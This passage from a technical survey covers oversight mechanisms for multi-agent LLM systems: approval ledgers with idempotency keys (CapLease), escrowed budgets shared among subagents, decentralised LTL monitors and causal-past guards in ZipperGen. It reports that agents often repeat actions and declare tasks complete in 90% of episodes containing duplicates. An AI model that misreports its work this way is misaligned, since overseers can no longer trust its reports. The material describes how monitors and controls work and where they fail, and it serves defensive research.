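The ledger holds at most one record for each pair of $\sigma$ and $e_u$. An agent that asks again after a lost acknowledgement gets the existing record back, with no new uses. The record also lists the agent, session and task, but changing any of these doesn't create another approval. A resumed agent or a new subagent therefore finds the same record, whereas in AgentCore a new session resets the count.

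If the user wants to send the same amount to the same person again, a second confirmation creates a second $e_u$. But if a network error makes the confirmation screen show one question twice, both answers must carry the same $e_u$, or one decision will produce two approvals.

CapLease must also recognise when two differently written calls are the same action, such as when an agent writes an amount as "500" and later as "500.00". Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that CapLease treated as different actions from 13.9% to 0.9%, and CapLease never treated calls with different effects as the same. It rejects calls that it can't classify.

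### Issued, prepared, committed

Each permitted use of an approval passes through three states:

| State | What the ledger knows | What happens after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| issued | the user has approved the action, and no agent has claimed this use | the agent asks again and gets the same record |
| prepared | one agent has claimed the use, and the request may have reached the bank | recovery repeats the request with the same key |
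| committed | the bank has returned a receipt with that key | nothing remains to be done |

A use changes from issued to prepared in one indivisible step, which succeeds only if the use is still in the issued state. If two subagents try to use the approval at the same moment, only one can claim it. A user may also withdraw the approval while an agent is trying to claim a use. If the ledger records the withdrawal first, the agent can't begin.

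When an agent claims a use, the ledger creates an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and not carry it out twice:

$$k = H(\nu \,\|\, j \,\|\, \text{tool})$$

$H$ is a hash function, $\nu$ identifies the approval record, and $j$ identifies the particular use. The same use always produces the same key, whichever agent or session sends the request.

The ledger records the claim before the agent contacts the bank, because the two systems can't share one transaction. The hook similarly counts an edit before it happens.

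In the lost-acknowledgement example, the restarted agent finds its use in the prepared state and repeats the request with the same key. The bank has already processed a request with that key, so it returns the original receipt, and the ledger marks the use as committed. If the first request had never arrived, the bank would make the transfer when it received the repeated one. The agent can therefore retry without checking whether the first request arrived.

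The paper sums up the guarantee in one line:

$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b$$

The ledger never issues more uses than were approved, and agents never claim more uses than it issued. These two limits depend only on the ledger. The limit on actual effects also depends on the bank honouring the key.

A parent agent can pass an approval to a subagent with a narrower scope or an earlier expiry date, but it can't change the action or the confirmation. The subagent's share comes out of the parent's, so they can't both use it.

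### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request by running three model families on 282 high-risk actions. They tested each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, which produced 10,152 trajectories.

| What happened after the first request | Agent made an equivalent request |
|---|---|
| the acknowledgement was lost | 58% |
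| the request timed out | 46% |
| the result was ambiguous | 31% |
| another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24% |
| all trajectories | 39.8% |

The three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. A service that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token for all 4,036 repeated requests, while CapLease issued none. This difference follows directly from the two designs, so how often agents ask is the more informative result.

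These are repeated requests, not double payments, and the best current models repeat requests less often when they can check what happened. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models over 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of six simulated services. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, and many of the services let the agent look up earlier actions. After a lost acknowledgement, frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models.

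Looking up whether the first request went through doesn't help if that request is still on its way. In that situation the same frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes, and when the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem when a request is delayed. Suppose a request times out. It may never arrive or it may arrive late, and until it arrives, every lookup returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that finishes the task in the first case must resend the request at some point. If the original request takes longer than that to arrive, the agent also resends it in the second case, and the action happens twice. Waiting is safe only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

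When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. Agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so a monitor can't rely on them to report these errors.

The choice of key is better left to a program than to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the instructions called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they called it an "Alternative key string". The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

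A program can also compute a key badly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key derived from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If a subagent takes over or the retry falls into the next interval, the recomputed key will be different, and the receiver will treat the retry as a new request. Conversely, two identical payments that the user intended would share a key if one agent made both in the same interval. CapLease avoids both errors because its key depends on the approval.

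### The restart tests and the server ledger

Xu and colleagues then killed and restarted the CapLease process in 12,000 test schedules that covered twelve points of failure. No spent approval became usable again, and agents never claimed more uses than the user had approved. No action happened twice when the receiver honoured the keys. In a control test where the receiver ignored them, duplicates appeared when the crash happened between the action and its receipt.

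Because a monitor could pass such tests by blocking everything, Xu and colleagues also ran 1,128 legitimate cases with budgets of one, two, five or ten uses. The agents could use the full budget in every case.

CapLease gives the agent a signed document that describes the approval. To test whether the document mattered, the researchers also built Server Ledger, which keeps the description on the server and gives the agent only a reference to it. Both versions use the same records and three states, and neither failed in any of the 282 actions in tests of crashes, simultaneous use, delegation and withdrawal. SUDP, an earlier protocol that ties a single-use grant to one exact operation, blocked a second use of the same grant but allowed a new grant for the same approval in all 282 workflows. The protection therefore comes from the durable record of the approval, and a team with one central server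 can do without the signed document. The document is useful mainly when separate components need to read and verify an approval's scope.

### One budget for parallel subagents

An approval for a single transfer specifies one exact action, while a budget covers many actions not yet specified. A parent agent may also divide a budget among subagents working in parallel.

Limiting each subagent to whatever the parent has left fails for the same reason as giving each one its own refund counter: three subagents could together spend three times the budget. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, point out this flaw in their own basic rule for delegation and add a condition on the sum:

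$$b^{\text{local}} + \sum_{j} b_j \le B^{\text{remaining}}$$

What the parent keeps plus what is reserved for its subagents may not exceed what the parent had. The runtime has to check the sum and reserve the shares in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two subagents could cause a lost update, as with the hooks' shared state file.

This error occurs in practice. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 agent frameworks and found this kind of race in 11 incidents. In a test, parallel subagents overspent in all 30 runs with an unlocked budget and in none with a correctly locked counter. Khan also wrote a Rust library in which code that copies a budget, or spends it after giving it away, doesn't compile. The library enforces the limit no better than the locked counter did, but it doesn't rely on programmers remembering to add a lock.

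Moving money from a parent agent to a subagent is easy to get wrong in other ways too. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent library that subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version of the library accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $100 could give a subagent minus $50 and end up with $150.

### Two approved payments, three actual ones

A correctly divided budget can still fail when a reply gets lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator has a budget of two payments and allocates one each to subagents A and B.

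| Step | Event | Units left, according to the coordinator | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B makes a payment | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A requests a payment, and the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | the request times out, and the coordinator takes back A's unit | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B receives that unit and makes another payment | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | A's delayed payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

The allocated shares never add up to more than the budget, so the condition on the sum always holds. Idempotency keys don't help either, because these are three different payments with three different keys. The mistake is the refund at step 3, when the coordinator can't distinguish a failed payment from a late one. A longer timeout wouldn't change this.

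Zhu and Wang therefore treat each unit of budget as a credit that is always in exactly one place. They borrow the idea from escrow methods in databases, which set aside part of a shared quantity so that several users can draw on it without exceeding the limit. The ledger distinguishes six places:

| Place | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$, available | the agent that holds the credit can spend it |
| $T$, in transit | one agent has given the credit away, and the other hasn't yet accepted it |
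| $R$, reserved | the credit covers a request that can't have left yet |
| $Q$, quarantined | the credit covers a request that may have left, with an unknown outcome |
| $C$, committed | a receipt confirms that the credit paid for something |
| $F$, forfeited | an administrator has given up on learning the outcome, and nobody may use the credit again |

The numbers in the six places always add up to the original budget $B$:

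$$A + T + R + Q + C + F = B$$

In the example, B's first payment puts one credit in $C$, and A's request puts the other in $Q$, where it stays after the timeout. When B requests another payment, the ledger rejects it because no credit is available. If A's delayed payment then goes through, its credit moves to $C$, for a total of two payments. If A's request never reached the bank, only one payment takes place and one credit remains unused, but the agents haven't overspent.

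### Reserving before sending

The ledger makes two changes before a request can be sent. It first moves enough credit for the maximum possible cost from available to reserved, and stores the planned request with its idempotency key. It then moves the credit to quarantine and releases the request for sending. After a crash between these changes, the ledger can return the credit because the request was never sent. If the crash comes after the second change, the ledger's records can't show whether the request was sent, so the credit stays charged even if the crash came just before sending.

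A credit can leave quarantine in three ways. A receipt moves the actual cost to $C$ and returns the rest. An administrator can also give up on the request, which moves the credit to $F$. The full credit becomes available again only with proof that the request had no effect and never will. This proof requires the receiver to block the request permanently, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, because the request could otherwise still arrive. A coordinator also needs a fence when it replaces a subagent that seems to have crashed. The old subagent may only have been slow, so the gateway has to reject any new requests from it. Requests the gateway had already accepted stay charged.

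*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested this kind of recovery with a commercial payment provider. Its system keeps one reservation for each approved action. After a lost reply, it allows a replacement request only when the provider confirms that the first request had no effect and can't take effect later. The replacement gets a new key but uses the old reservation, so the system still charges the budget only once. CapLease instead repeats the original request with the original key, which is simpler but doesn't help when the agent needs to abandon that request and make a new one.

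In Stripe's test mode, the researchers cancelled 30 payments and replaced each with a new one. Stripe rejected every later attempt to confirm a cancelled payment, and each replacement went through once. In 10 further runs, AID-Guard crashed after Stripe cancelled the payment but before AID-Guard recorded the cancellation. After restarting, it blocked the replacement until a lookup confirmed the cancellation. In another 30 runs, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these runs don't show what happens when the confirmation takes effect first, although other trials covered payments that had already succeeded.

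The policy algebra's condition stops parallel subagents from starting with more money than their parent had, but it doesn't cover the lost reply in the two-unit example. AID-Guard handles the lost reply for one reservation but doesn't divide a budget among subagents. Zhu and Wang's ledger covers both but has been tested less. An exhaustive check of a small model with two credits and two agents found no overspending in 16,592 states. When the researchers changed the model to allow refunds after a timeout, the check found the error within a few steps. A working prototype passed ten scripted tests, which included nine killed processes. The prototype doesn't transfer credits between separate databases, so the evidence for subagents on different machines is limited to the proof and the small models.

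### Subagents that lose contact

Suppose two subagents share one remaining credit that belongs to neither, and the connection between them fails. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can both keep to the budget and leave each subagent free to spend that credit without asking anyone.

When only subagent P needs to make a payment and it can't reach anyone, it must approve the payment using only the information it has. The same is true of subagent Q when only Q needs to pay. When both need to pay, each has the same information as when it was the only one paying, so both approve and the same credit is spent twice. Letting each subagent decide at random doesn't help, because both may still approve.

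The coordinator can avoid this by allotting the credits before the connection fails. If two subagents share an allowance of three refunds, the coordinator might give two credits to one and one credit to the other. Each can issue refunds up to its share without contacting anyone, and together they can't exceed three. A subagent that has used up its share must wait, even if the other subagent never needs its remaining credit. If the connection fails while one subagent is transferring a credit to the other, neither can use that credit until they settle which one holds it.

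When subagents finish and a reviewer combines their work, the reviewer can read both results, but it can't get its budget by adding up the balances they report. If both balances trace back to the same original credit, the sum counts it twice. Each remaining credit has to move to the reviewer in a recorded transfer that removes it from the subagent.

### Unused money

A ledger that always reserves the maximum cost leaves part of the budget idle. Khan's default estimation method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost of a model call, with a median of 2.5 times. At that average, a $60 budget supports only about $10 worth of simultaneous calls, and the unused money is released as the calls finish. Estimates based on the provider's token counts came close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call.

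Some calls have no reliable maximum cost. According to Khan, providers of reasoning models charge for hidden tokens that the output length limit doesn't cover. For these models, the team also needs a spending limit at the provider.

Unused shares and requests with unknown outcomes tie up more of the budget. A faulty or compromised subagent can also lock up its whole share by starting requests that never finish. The ledger prevents it from overspending, but the team still needs to limit how much each subagent may reserve at a time.

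Strict approvals also stop agents from finishing some legitimate work. AID-Guard's strictest setting requires each call to match an approved list exactly and allows each entry only once. Under this setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without AID-Guard, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 instead of 42. In a later comparison, a looser setting that allowed some variation and up to three uses raised the totals from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. Most failures came from the lists rather than the recovery protocol, because the calls' arguments didn't match the approved ones. Telling an agent why a call was refused can also help. In CapLease's tests on 100 attacked tasks, agents completed 9 safely without an explanation, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they could use the reason to make a new plan.

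### A ledger that everyone has to trust

CapLease assumes that nobody restores an old copy of the ledger. An old copy may list a spent approval as unused. Restoring an outdated bit for the deploy rule causes the same kind of error, but here money is at stake. Like Ferrando's proof, CapLease also assumes that agents can't reach the bank another way, such as by using their own credentials.

The tool descriptions must also be correct. When Xu and colleagues wrongly labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of the 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action. The earlier check treated those actions as harmless, and the ledger can only count uses of an approval that have passed that check.

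These checks needn't slow agents much. CapLease added 0.92 milliseconds per action on average. The unoptimised AID-Guard prototype took 6.8 seconds to complete an action, compared with 2.9 seconds without its checks.

Support from the receiving service is harder to get. In Li's sandbox, which follows the conventions of real services, the payment service accepts idempotency keys, but the email, support ticket and deployment services don't. If a service offers neither keys nor a way to cancel a pending request, no ledger on the agent's side can guarantee that an action happens exactly once. In that case, the safest response to a lost reply is to leave the credit in quarantine and ask a person to find out what happened.

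Keys also expire. The email service Resend, which Tong and colleagues also tested, stores them for 24 hours. If an agent stops on Friday with an email in the prepared state and resumes on Monday, Resend will treat a retry with the old key as a new request, and the recipient may get the email twice. The recovery program should check how old the prepared entry is before it retries. If the key may have expired, the program should look up the outcome or ask a person.

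## Dividing one rule among several monitors: decentralized LTL monitoring

A budget ledger can enforce a limit because every payment goes through it, but some systems have no such central point. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the example of a car that must warn its passengers if anyone is not wearing a seat belt above a certain speed. A central monitor would need constant readings from every seat, and those would compete with more urgent messages on the car's network. Bauer and Falcone instead give each component its own monitor, which receives only that component's events. The monitors exchange messages to determine whether the car as a whole obeys the rule.

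Agents can be in a similar position. Suppose subagent A runs tests, subagent B runs security scans and subagent C looks after a staging server, each on its own machine. Let $a$ mean that the tests are passing, $b$ that the latest scan is clean and $c$ that the server is healthy. The team wants all three to be true at the same time at least once. No subagent's monitor can check this rule alone. It has the same form as Bauer and Falcone's worked example, "eventually a, b and c together".

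### The rewritten rule as monitor state

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how events may follow one another. The example needs one temporal operator, $\mathbf{F}$, which means "now or at some later step":

$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}(a \land b \land c)$$

Its counterpart $\mathbf{G}$, "now and at every later step", is the $\square$ of the earlier rules.

After each event, a monitor rewrites the rule into what must still hold from the next step on. This is called formula progression. For an event $\sigma$, which lists everything that holds at that step, the function $P$ rewrites the two operators as follows:

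$$P(\mathbf{F}\psi, \sigma) = P(\psi, \sigma) \lor \mathbf{F}\psi \qquad\quad P(\mathbf{G}\psi, \sigma) = P(\psi, \sigma) \land \mathbf{G}\psi$$

"Eventually $\psi$" is satisfied if $\psi$ holds now, and otherwise it carries over to the next step. "Always $\psi$" requires $\psi$ now and "always $\psi$" from the next step on. If the formula is rewritten to true or false, that is the verdict. Otherwise the rewritten formula is the monitor state, and $P$ is the update function.

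The deploy rule works this way too. An edit adds "no deployment until the tests pass" to the original rule, and a test pass removes that condition. These two forms of the rule correspond to the values 0 and 1 of the stored bit.

### Events that a monitor can't receive

A central monitor can treat anything missing from an event as false, but a local monitor can't, because it never receives most of the events. If the rule were "whenever A deploys, B's scan is clean", A's monitor would report a violation at every deployment. If the rule were "eventually a, b and c together", each monitor would always find two of the three missing, so none would ever report success.

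Bauer and Falcone therefore distinguish "didn't happen" from "happened or not, but somewhere else". When a monitor rewrites a single proposition $p$, the result depends on which monitor can observe it:

| Which monitor observes $p$ | Does $p$ hold at this step? | $p$ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| this one | yes | true |
| this one | no | false |
| another one | this monitor can't tell | $\overline{\mathbf{X}}p$ |

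Here $\overline{\mathbf{X}}p$ means "$p$ held one step ago". The last case turns the missing information into a question about the past. If the question is still unanswered one step later, it gains another $\overline{\mathbf{X}}$. Each monitor keeps a short log of its own recent events to answer such questions.

At the end of a step, a monitor with open questions sends its whole formula to a monitor that can answer the oldest one. If several are equally old, a fixed order of the monitors determines the recipient. The sender keeps no copy, and the recipient joins the formula to its own with "and".

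### Four steps, seven messages

In the paper's example, $a$ and $b$ hold at step 0, all three hold at step 1, and none hold afterwards. In the table, $b_0$ means "$b$ held at step 0", which is easier to read than a chain of $\overline{\mathbf{X}}$ operators.

| Step | What holds | A's formula | B's formula | C's formula | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a, b$ | $(b_0 \land c_0) \lor \varphi$ | $(a_0 \land c_0) \lor \varphi$ | $\varphi$ | A to B, B to A |
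| 1 | $a, b, c$ | $c_0 \lor (b_1 \land c_1) \lor \varphi$ | $c_0 \lor (a_1 \land c_1) \lor \varphi$ | $(a_1 \land b_1) \lor \varphi$ | A to C, B to C, C to A |
| 2 | nothing | $b_1 \lor \varphi$ | none | $(a_1 \land b_1) \lor \varphi$ | A to B, C to A |
| 3 | nothing | $b_1 \lor \varphi$ | true | none | |

After step 0, A's monitor has two open questions of the same age, so it follows the fixed order and sends its formula to B. B's monitor sends its formula to A for the same reason. $c$ didn't hold at step 0, so C's monitor can already rule that step out. It keeps the original rule and sends nothing.

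At step 1 the rule is satisfied, but no monitor has enough information to report it. A looks up $a_0$ in its log and finds it true, so the oldest value it still needs is $c_0$. B also needs $c_0$, so both send their formulas to C. C needs $a_1$ and $b_1$ and sends its formula to A.

At step 2, C finds that $c_0$ was false and $c_1$ true. A evaluates $a_1$ and passes the remaining term, $b_1$, to B. At step 3, B finds $b_1$ in its log, and the whole formula becomes true. The formulas above follow the paper's rules. The paper's table has an extra term for A at steps 2 and 3, and its text attributes the verdict to both A and B, but neither error affects the method.

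The monitors needed seven messages. Three components reporting to a central monitor at steps 0 and 1 would have sent six.

### How late a verdict can be

B reported at step 3 what had become true at step 1. Bauer and Falcone (2016), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, the journal version of the earlier paper, prove a limit on this delay. Let $u$ be the trace so far, $n$ the number of components, and $v$ either true or false. If a central monitor reaches verdict $v$ on $u$, the local monitors reach it within $n$ further steps, whatever happens in those steps:

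$$u \models_C \varphi = v \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; u\,u' \models_D \varphi = v \quad \text{for every } u' \text{ with } |u'| \ge n$$

$C$ stands for the central monitor and $D$ for the decentralised ones. A formula travels to one monitor at a time, and each monitor can evaluate the parts of the formula about its own component, so no part waits more than $n$ steps. Each monitor therefore needs to store only its last $n$ events. A local monitor never reports a verdict that the central one wouldn't.

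The 2011 paper compares its monitors with an ideal one that reaches each verdict as early as logically possible. The journal version compares them with a central monitor that uses the same rewriting, because rewriting can fail to show that a complicated rule is true whatever happens.

The theorem assumes perfect synchrony. All components share a clock that moves in discrete steps, computation takes no time, and every message arrives by the next step. The set of components is fixed, no messages are lost, and no monitors crash. Some industrial networks, such as the FlexRay bus in cars, come close to this.

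### Fewer messages, larger messages

The 2011 experiments used three components and 1,000 random formulas of each size. The local monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as a central design. For formulas built from common specification patterns, they sent 4% to 22% as many, and the delay was usually negligible.

These savings depend on how often components report in the central design. In the 2011 comparison, every component reports at every step, even if nothing has changed. The 2016 experiments also include a central design in which components report only changes. The results below are for the "response" pattern, where one kind of event must eventually follow another.

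| Central reporting | Chance that a proposition holds at a step | Messages to central monitor | Messages between local monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| every step | 50% | 1,909 | 386 |
| changes only | 50% | 928 | 358 |
| changes only | 10% | 367 | 382 |
| changes only | 1% | 13 | 105 |

In the last row, the decentralised method sends eight times as many messages as the central one, and for another pattern it sends nine times as many. Agent monitors are probably closer to this end of the table, because deployments and approvals are rare on a clock that ticks every second, and a harness naturally sends an event only when something happens.

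Message counts also don't include message size. A local monitor sends a whole formula, which can grow with every event. Bauer and Falcone's program continuously simplifies the formulas to keep them from growing too large. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum, 2018) measures the sizes and proposes an alternative that uses a tableau, a tree that breaks a formula down into the different ways of satisfying it. Every monitor builds the same tree and numbers the formulas in it, so a message needs only a formula's number and its value (true, false or unknown). The monitors pass these messages around a fixed ring.

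A single value can convey several facts. Suppose the formula is $a_1 \land \lnot a_2 \land b \land \lnot c$ (here the subscripts number A's two propositions) and A reports "unknown" to B. A observes both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and would have reported "false" if $a_1$ were false or $a_2$ were true, so B can infer that $a_1$ is true and $a_2$ is false.

On the response pattern, formula progression used 425 messages totaling 22,000 bits, while the better of the two tableau versions used 515 messages totaling 1,211 bits. The tableau version also reduced memory from 1,540 bits to 17.5. Across all nine patterns, it cut total message size by a factor of 2 to 20, usually with slightly more messages. The paper also reports results for random formulas, but its message counts there for Bauer and Falcone's method are identical to the central monitor's counts in the 2011 paper. This looks like a copying error,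 so the pattern results are the safer comparison.

*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) handles growth differently, by replacing the formula with a predictably sized record of an automaton's execution. This data structure also guarantees that monitors with the same information agree, regardless of the order in which it arrived.

### What goes wrong with subagents

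Subagents on one machine can share a central monitor, as the hooks in Claude Code do with a state file. The decentralised method matters only when subagents run on separate machines or belong to different organisations, but its assumptions are hardest to meet in those cases.

The delay bound is measured in steps, and each step has to be long enough for every message to arrive. With ten subagents and one-second steps, a verdict can come ten seconds late. That is fine for an alarm, but a monitor that blocks deployments would have to hold each deployment until the verdict arrived.

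A parent agent can also start a new subagent, D, halfway through a run. The rule has no proposition for D's edits, and the other monitors have nowhere to send questions about those edits. The tableau method has the same problem because its inferences depend on every monitor having the same list of which monitor observes which propositions.

The worst case is a subagent that stops without notice. If B's machine fails just before step 3 in the example, the formula that A sent to B is lost. A then receives C's formula, fills in the value of $a_1$, and sends the rest to B, so that formula is lost too. A and C have no formula left and will never report anything again, even if $a$, $b$ and $c$ all hold later. Keeping a copy of the original rule in each monitor would let monitoring continue, but $b_1$ would still be lost unless B's log had been stored elsewhere.

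A tree of monitors might suit subagents better than free exchange among monitors, since each subagent already has a parent. *Organising LTL monitors over distributed systems with a global clock* calls this arrangement choreography. Each monitor passes its partial results to the one above it, but the method still needs a global clock.

### Giving up the shared clock

The effect of relaxing the synchrony assumption depends on which part a system gives up. In *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019), processes can change state at any time instead of in step, but they can still read a common clock. The algorithm remains sound and complete, so it gives no wrong verdicts and misses none.

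Under partial synchrony, machines have separate clocks that a protocol such as NTP keeps within some distance $\epsilon$ of each other. If two events on different machines are less than $\epsilon$ apart, the monitor may be unable to tell which came first. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) argues that any monitor must then trade off accuracy, concurrency and efficiency. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) gives up some accuracy for speed, because checking all the possible orders takes too much computation on large logs. For agents the uncertainty may be small, since their actions are often seconds apart and synchronised clocks usually differ by much less, but two parallel subagents can still finish at almost the same moment.

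When nothing limits how far clocks can differ, a monitor may have to track several possible verdicts, because concurrent events could have happened in more than one order. In Hasabelnaby's *Decentralized Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications in Distributed Systems* (2016), each monitor tracks these verdicts with its own copy of the automaton for the whole rule. In tests on a group of iOS devices, the overhead grew only linearly with the number of processes and events. "At the same time" has no definite meaning in such a system, so it can be better to write rules about which messages had reached an agent when it acted, as *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* does.

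### Monitors that crash

When monitors can crash and messages can take any amount of time, the monitors are not guaranteed to agree on what happened. In *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, each monitor gives its own verdict, and the overall verdict is worked out from the whole set of verdicts.

Even "true", "false" and "unknown" may be too few verdicts for several monitors to check one rule together. One example is a rule that every request for approval must get an answer and that no answer may come before its request. A central monitor can check this rule with four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. Four aren't enough when there are two such pairs of requests and answers and two monitors that may crash. For example, a monitor that has received an answer without its request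 can't report a violation, because the other monitor may have received the request.

The number of verdicts a rule needs depends on how often its truth value can flip as more information about the current state arrives. If it can flip at most $k$ times, $2\lceil k/2 \rceil + 4$ verdicts are enough, and for every $k$ there are rules that need at least $k+1$. For $k = 4$, eight verdicts are enough and some rules need at least five.

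### When the monitor has to answer "unknown"

A monitor that decides whether to allow an action also has a deadline. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that if reports can go missing, no such monitor can be sound (never giving a false all-clear or a false alarm), decisive (never answering "unknown") and available (always answering by the deadline) all at once.

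The proof uses two runs that the monitor can't tell apart, as in Ferrando's condition for a sufficient view. If a violation consists of one event at A and another at B, the monitor can't distinguish a run in which B's report is lost from one in which B did nothing, so "unknown" is the only verdict at the deadline that is sound in both.

The monitor can answer "unknown" less often if it can confirm that no events are missing. In Kekatos and colleagues' design, each node numbers its own events, so a jump from 56 to 58 shows that event 57 is missing. This numbering can't show that a node's last event was lost, so each node also regularly sends a short report with the time and its highest event number so far. The monitor uses a clock on its own side to detect when the reports stop.

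The design was tested on monitors for a surveillance swarm of four robots, with a language model planning the missions. Three runs contained nine violations. Separate monitors on each robot gave a false all-clear for all nine, a central monitor that used whatever arrived gave one for three, and the new design gave none. The regular reports used only 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period. Without them, the monitor gave 25 false all-clears in 72 checks.

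Robots that left the swarm caused a separate problem. When a robot responsible for one sector left, no robot observed that sector, which broke the rule. A monitor that treated silence as a legitimate departure wrongly reported 24 times that the rule held. One that counted the silent robot as still a member reached no verdict in 27 checks where the departure had already settled the outcome. The errors disappeared when robots recorded joining and leaving as numbered events. A harness could record a similar event each time it starts or stops a subagent.

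The researchers also destroyed a coordinator, a node that collects events from several robots and forwards them. The monitor could not detect the loss of the coordinator's unsent events for the rest of the mission if the coordinator had numbered them, but it could detect the loss at an affected robot's next report if the robots had numbered their own events. The false all-clears stopped only when the monitor limited each verdict to the period that every robot's reports had fully covered, which delayed verdicts by about four time steps on average. The lost events could be recovered only if the robots kept them until the final monitor, not just the coordinator, had confirmed receipt. A parent agent that collects its subagents' logs has the same role as the coordinator, so each subagent's harness should number its events and keep them until the monitor confirms receipt.

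For the deploy rule, the monitor has to establish that no subagent has edited the code since the tests passed, and an empty log doesn't prove that. Before allowing a deployment, it would need a report from every subagent's harness covering the time since the test run, and until it has them all, its verdict is "unknown". If a subagent stops reporting, blocking on "unknown" stops the deployment, possibly permanently. Someone then has to find out whether that subagent changed anything, or rerun the tests on a fixed commit that it can't alter.

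## Monitors that travel with messages: Causal Past Logic in ZipperGen

A team can sometimes let a committer (the agent that merges code changes) act before every subagent has reported, as long as the information the committer has received so far shows no reason to stop. The committer's monitor can check this rule immediately, without querying other monitors, if every ordinary message between agents also carries a copy of the sender's monitor state.

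*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* defines a logic (CPL) for such rules and adds it to ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for multi-agent workflows.

### One workflow, several programs

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes ZipperGen, in which a developer writes a single global workflow that specifies who sends what to whom, who runs which tool or model, and who makes each decision. ZipperGen derives a local program for each agent and runs these programs concurrently. Each pair of agents has one queue in each direction, which delivers messages in the order they were sent.

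Every branch and loop has an owner. After the owner chooses, its program sends the choice to the other agents involved, which often couldn't work it out themselves. Suppose agent A tosses a coin to decide whether a loop continues, and agent B has to take one step per round. B couldn't determine the number of rounds from the workflow's own messages.

These extra control messages also prevent deadlocks. Bollig and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that any partial run of a valid workflow can be continued to a complete one. The proof covers the pattern of messages, so it doesn't guarantee that a model call will return or that a loop will end.

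A workflow without deadlocks can still merge code based on an outdated test result. CPL therefore lets the condition on a branch, called a guard, refer to events at other agents. The guard's value decides which branch the workflow takes, so the guard both expresses the rule and enforces it.

### The committer's rule

In the paper's code-review workflow, an orchestrator gives a patch to a test runner and a security agent, which work in parallel. Either may send another report after its first, for instance if the required tests pass but a further check then finds a regression. When a version of the patch is ready, the orchestrator proposes it to the committer as a merge candidate, which triggers the committer's decision.

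The committer may merge if the required tests have passed with no later failure visible to it, and the security scan has cleared the patch with no later critical issue visible to it. Both results must be for the proposed candidate. "Visible" needs an exact definition because the agents don't share memory or a clock.

### Causal order and vector clocks

Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines, without reference to clock time, what it means for one event to precede another. Event $a$ precedes event $b$ if both belong to the same process and $a$ came first, if $a$ sends a message and $b$ receives it, or if a chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$. If neither event precedes the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

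The causal past of a decision consists of every event that precedes it. A vector clock tracks this with one counter per agent. Each agent adds 1 to its own counter at every event and attaches all its counters to every message it sends. When an agent receives a message, it raises each of its counters to the message's value if that is higher, then adds 1 to its own counter for the receipt.

The following run leaves out the security agent, whose reports work the same way, and the messages that handed out the patch. The steps are listed in real-time order.

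| Step | Event | Test runner | Orchestrator | Committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test runner: required tests pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | test runner sends "passed" to committer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | committer receives "passed" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | orchestrator sends merge proposal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | committer receives proposal | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | test runner: further check fails | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | test runner sends "failed" to committer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
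| 8 | committer decides | 2 | 1 | 3 |

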